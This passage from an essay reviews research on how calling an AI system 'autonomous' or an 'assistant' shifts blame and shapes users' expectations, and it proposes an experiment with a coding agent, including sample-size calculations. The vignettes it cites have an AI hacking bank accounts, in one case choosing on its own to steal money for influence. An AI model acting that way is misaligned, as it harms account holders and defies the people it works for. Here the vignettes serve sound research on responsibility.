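Many critics fear that the word "autonomous" shifts blame onto machines. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) shows that a system's actions can shift blame onto it. Carro and Lagnado gave British and American participants short stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts for money. Participants rated the AI and its user separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the loss and how much each was to blame.

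In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, so the AI chooses neither the goal nor the means. In another, the user tells the AI only to make money, and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. In the last, the AI decides for itself that money would give it influence and steals some. The table gives the average ratings.

| What the AI chooses | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
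|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| Goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Readers shifted blame from the user to the AI when the AI chose the means, but they did not blame it more when it also chose the goal. Ordinary people therefore don't seem to reserve blame for machines that choose their own goals, contrary to what the three-condition definition would suggest. But each version had only about 54 readers, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference. The paper also reports recruiting 159 people for this comparison and analysing 162, an error too small to explain the differences in blame.

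The two versions of the story differ in more than the AI's freedom. The user orders a crime in the first and makes an innocent request in the second, which alone would explain why people blamed the user less in the second, even if they gave no thought to the AI's autonomy. The comparison is more informative about blame for the AI, which commits the same theft in both versions and received 26 more points of blame when the theft was its own idea.

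All of these differences come from changes in the behaviour described in the stories. Nobody read the same story with the system called an "autonomous agent" in one version and a "tool" in another. The results suggest that people will probably blame a system more if its name leads them to believe it chose its own means. They don't show whether a name does lead people to believe this, and people who already know what the system did may rely little on its name.

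Another experiment comes closer to testing a change of description. Carro and Lagnado rewrote the second story so that a language model interprets the request and plans the hacking, and an "agentic tool" carries it out. The user still asked only for money, but blame for the user fell from 49.7 to 28.2 points. The agentic tool received 79.3 points and the language model 69.9.

That nine-point gap may not be due to the word "agentic", because the tool also moved the money, and people tend to blame whoever acts last. The fall in the user's blame is more striking, and suggests that describing one product as several components can make its user look less responsible. However, the participants in the two versions came from separate rounds of recruitment, and the second group was on average about eight years older, so the comparison is less reliable than one between people assigned at random.

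In a further experiment, adding the system's developer to the story reduced ratings for the user but barely affected those for the AI. So mentioning another responsible human doesn't necessarily take blame away from the machine. A company that wants customers to stop blaming its agent may need to do more than identify itself.

### What carries over to AI agents

The driving survey is the best evidence for a large effect, but its respondents knew only a name. People choosing a coding agent usually know more. They may have seen a demonstration or tried the product for free, and once they use it they can see whether it stops to ask for approval. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites a study in which 248 people used an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the agent's plans and the user's involvement in carrying them out affected how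 much people trusted the agent and how well that trust matched its performance.

A misleading name may still affect people's expectations after they have used a system for a while. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research which found that people's expectations of general-purpose AI systems depend on their early experiences, and that people revise them cautiously from one task to the next. A name might influence which task somebody tries first. A developer who hears "autonomous agent" may start by delegating an entire bug fix, while one who hears "assistant" may start by asking for an explanation of the code. If both are satisfied with the results, they could still be using the same product differently a year later.

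Experience can also leave gaps in people's understanding. In a second IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's position of a Mercedes with automated steering and speed control, and said what the systems were doing. Most struggled when a car ahead was still out of range and the system had not detected it. A short training session helped people notice when the steering function had switched off, but they often still couldn't explain why. Similarly, if a test never contradicts the request, a developer can watch the coding agent fix prices for months without learning what it would do in that case.

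Names probably matter most to people who never use the system. The shop's manager decides whether to pay for a reviewer, and an insurer or a juror may know the agent only from documents. None of them will correct a wrong impression by watching it work. They are like Teoh's drivers in this respect, but also like the readers in Hou and colleagues' experiment, whose views hardly changed with the wording. Wording may have affected the drivers more because they were judging a particular product with a memorable name, while the readers were giving opinions about AI in general, which they had probably already heard a great deal about.

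Advertising makes it harder to tell how much the name itself affects what buyers expect. Tesla's buyers read "Autopilot" next to claims about trips that required nothing of the driver, and a company that sells an "AI employee" will usually say the product does an employee's work. If buyers overestimate such a product, renaming it won't help much unless the company also changes what it promises.

### An experiment on names for AI agents

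An experiment can isolate the effect of the name by holding these other influences constant. It could use the coding agent's forty overnight edits, one of them faulty, and change only the system's name, assigned at random from "autonomous agent", "AI assistant", "AI tool", "assisted iterative engine" and "G0034". "G0034" would provide the baseline that the driving survey lacked.

1. Participants read one sentence saying that a shop uses the system, with its assigned name, to fix pricing software. They estimate how likely it is to finish an eight-hour repair correctly without help, and say whether they think a person approves most of its edits.
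2. They read the log of the night's work, which doesn't mention approvals, and answer the same questions again. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how much of any effect survives once people know what the system did.
3. They review the forty edits for 20 minutes. The researchers record how long each person spends and whether he or she finds the faulty edit.
4. They learn about the wrong refunds and rate how much blame the system, the developer who started it, the shop and the maker each deserve.

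The blame ratings should use a separate scale for each party, as Carro and Lagnado's did, so that participants can blame both the maker and the shop. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) uses a single slider with an employee at one end and an AI, or a second employee, at the other, so giving one party more responsibility means giving the other less. The paper does have good wording for a check on the name itself, in its question about which member of a team had more autonomy "to do as they please". It also randomises the order of the slider's labels, which is worth copying.

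The reviewing task needs participants who can read simple code. The other questions also suit the general public, and managers who buy software would be useful participants too. The researchers should keep everyone in the main analysis, including people who read carelessly, because if wording affects who passes a reading test, excluding those who fail leaves groups that are no longer comparable. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, 25 of 200 people failed the reading test after text that described language models in human-like terms, compared with 38 of 200 after the plain text.

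#### How many people it needs

The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size, and a 5 percent significance level, which is a 5 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference when none exists.

Suppose the share of people who say that a person approved most of the edits is p₁ under one name and p₂ under another, with p̄ the average of the two. The number needed for each name is

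n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a gap as large as the one in the driving survey, p₁ is 0.48, p₂ is 0.33 and p̄ is 0.405. The two terms in the square brackets are about 1.361 and 0.576. The square of their sum is about 3.75. Dividing that by 0.15 squared, or 0.0225, gives about 167 people per name.

To tell 40 percent from 35 percent, the researchers need about 1,470 people per name, nearly nine times the 167 needed for a 15-point gap, mainly because this gap is a third of the size and the formula divides by its square. Hou and colleagues found little or no effect, so it would be unwise to plan only for a 15-point gap. With 167 people per name, the estimated difference would be uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so finding no significant difference would be compatible with a name that misled one person in twelve.

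These figures are for comparing two names. If the researchers compare each of the other four names with "G0034", they have four chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent significance threshold by four, which gives 1.25 percent for each comparison. The experiment then needs about 238 people per name to detect the larger gap and 2,090 per name to detect the smaller one, or 10,450 people across all five names for the smaller gap.

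A sample of 10,450 people is affordable if the tasks are short. Paying each person £0.90, as Carro and Lagnado did in their later experiments, would cost about £9,400. Paying $16.50, as Hou and colleagues did for a session of up to an hour, would cost about $172,000. A sensible compromise is to put the short questions to everyone and give the review of forty edits to a smaller group, though the review could then detect only a large difference.

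#### Separating the name from the facts about supervision

If "assisted" makes people assume that somebody approved the edits, a company might prevent this mistake by saying that nobody did. To test this, half the participants would read a log with the line "No person approved these edits" at the top, and the other half would read the same log without it. If the name affects what participants assume only when the line is missing, the company can keep any name as long as it tells people that nobody approved the edits.

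The fourth experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) repeated the third without the explicit labels for autonomy and sentience. The researchers recruited 1,530 people in the United States, roughly double the previous sample, because the third experiment had been too small to show reliably how one factor changed the effect of another.

Suppose the names "autonomous agent" and "assisted iterative engine" produce a 15-point gap without the extra line, and adding the line halves that gap. Researchers would need roughly 1,300 people in each of four groups to detect the reduction, about eight times as many as to detect the original gap, because they must estimate two differences and compare them.

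The researchers could test whether the gap closes with use by following developers for a month as they work with the same coding agent, presented under different names. Asking each developer the same questions at the start and end would require fewer people than comparing new users with experienced ones, because each person's first answers would serve as a baseline. The agent's harness could also record how often developers open an edit before accepting it, which would show whether the name changes how people supervise the system as well as how they describe it.
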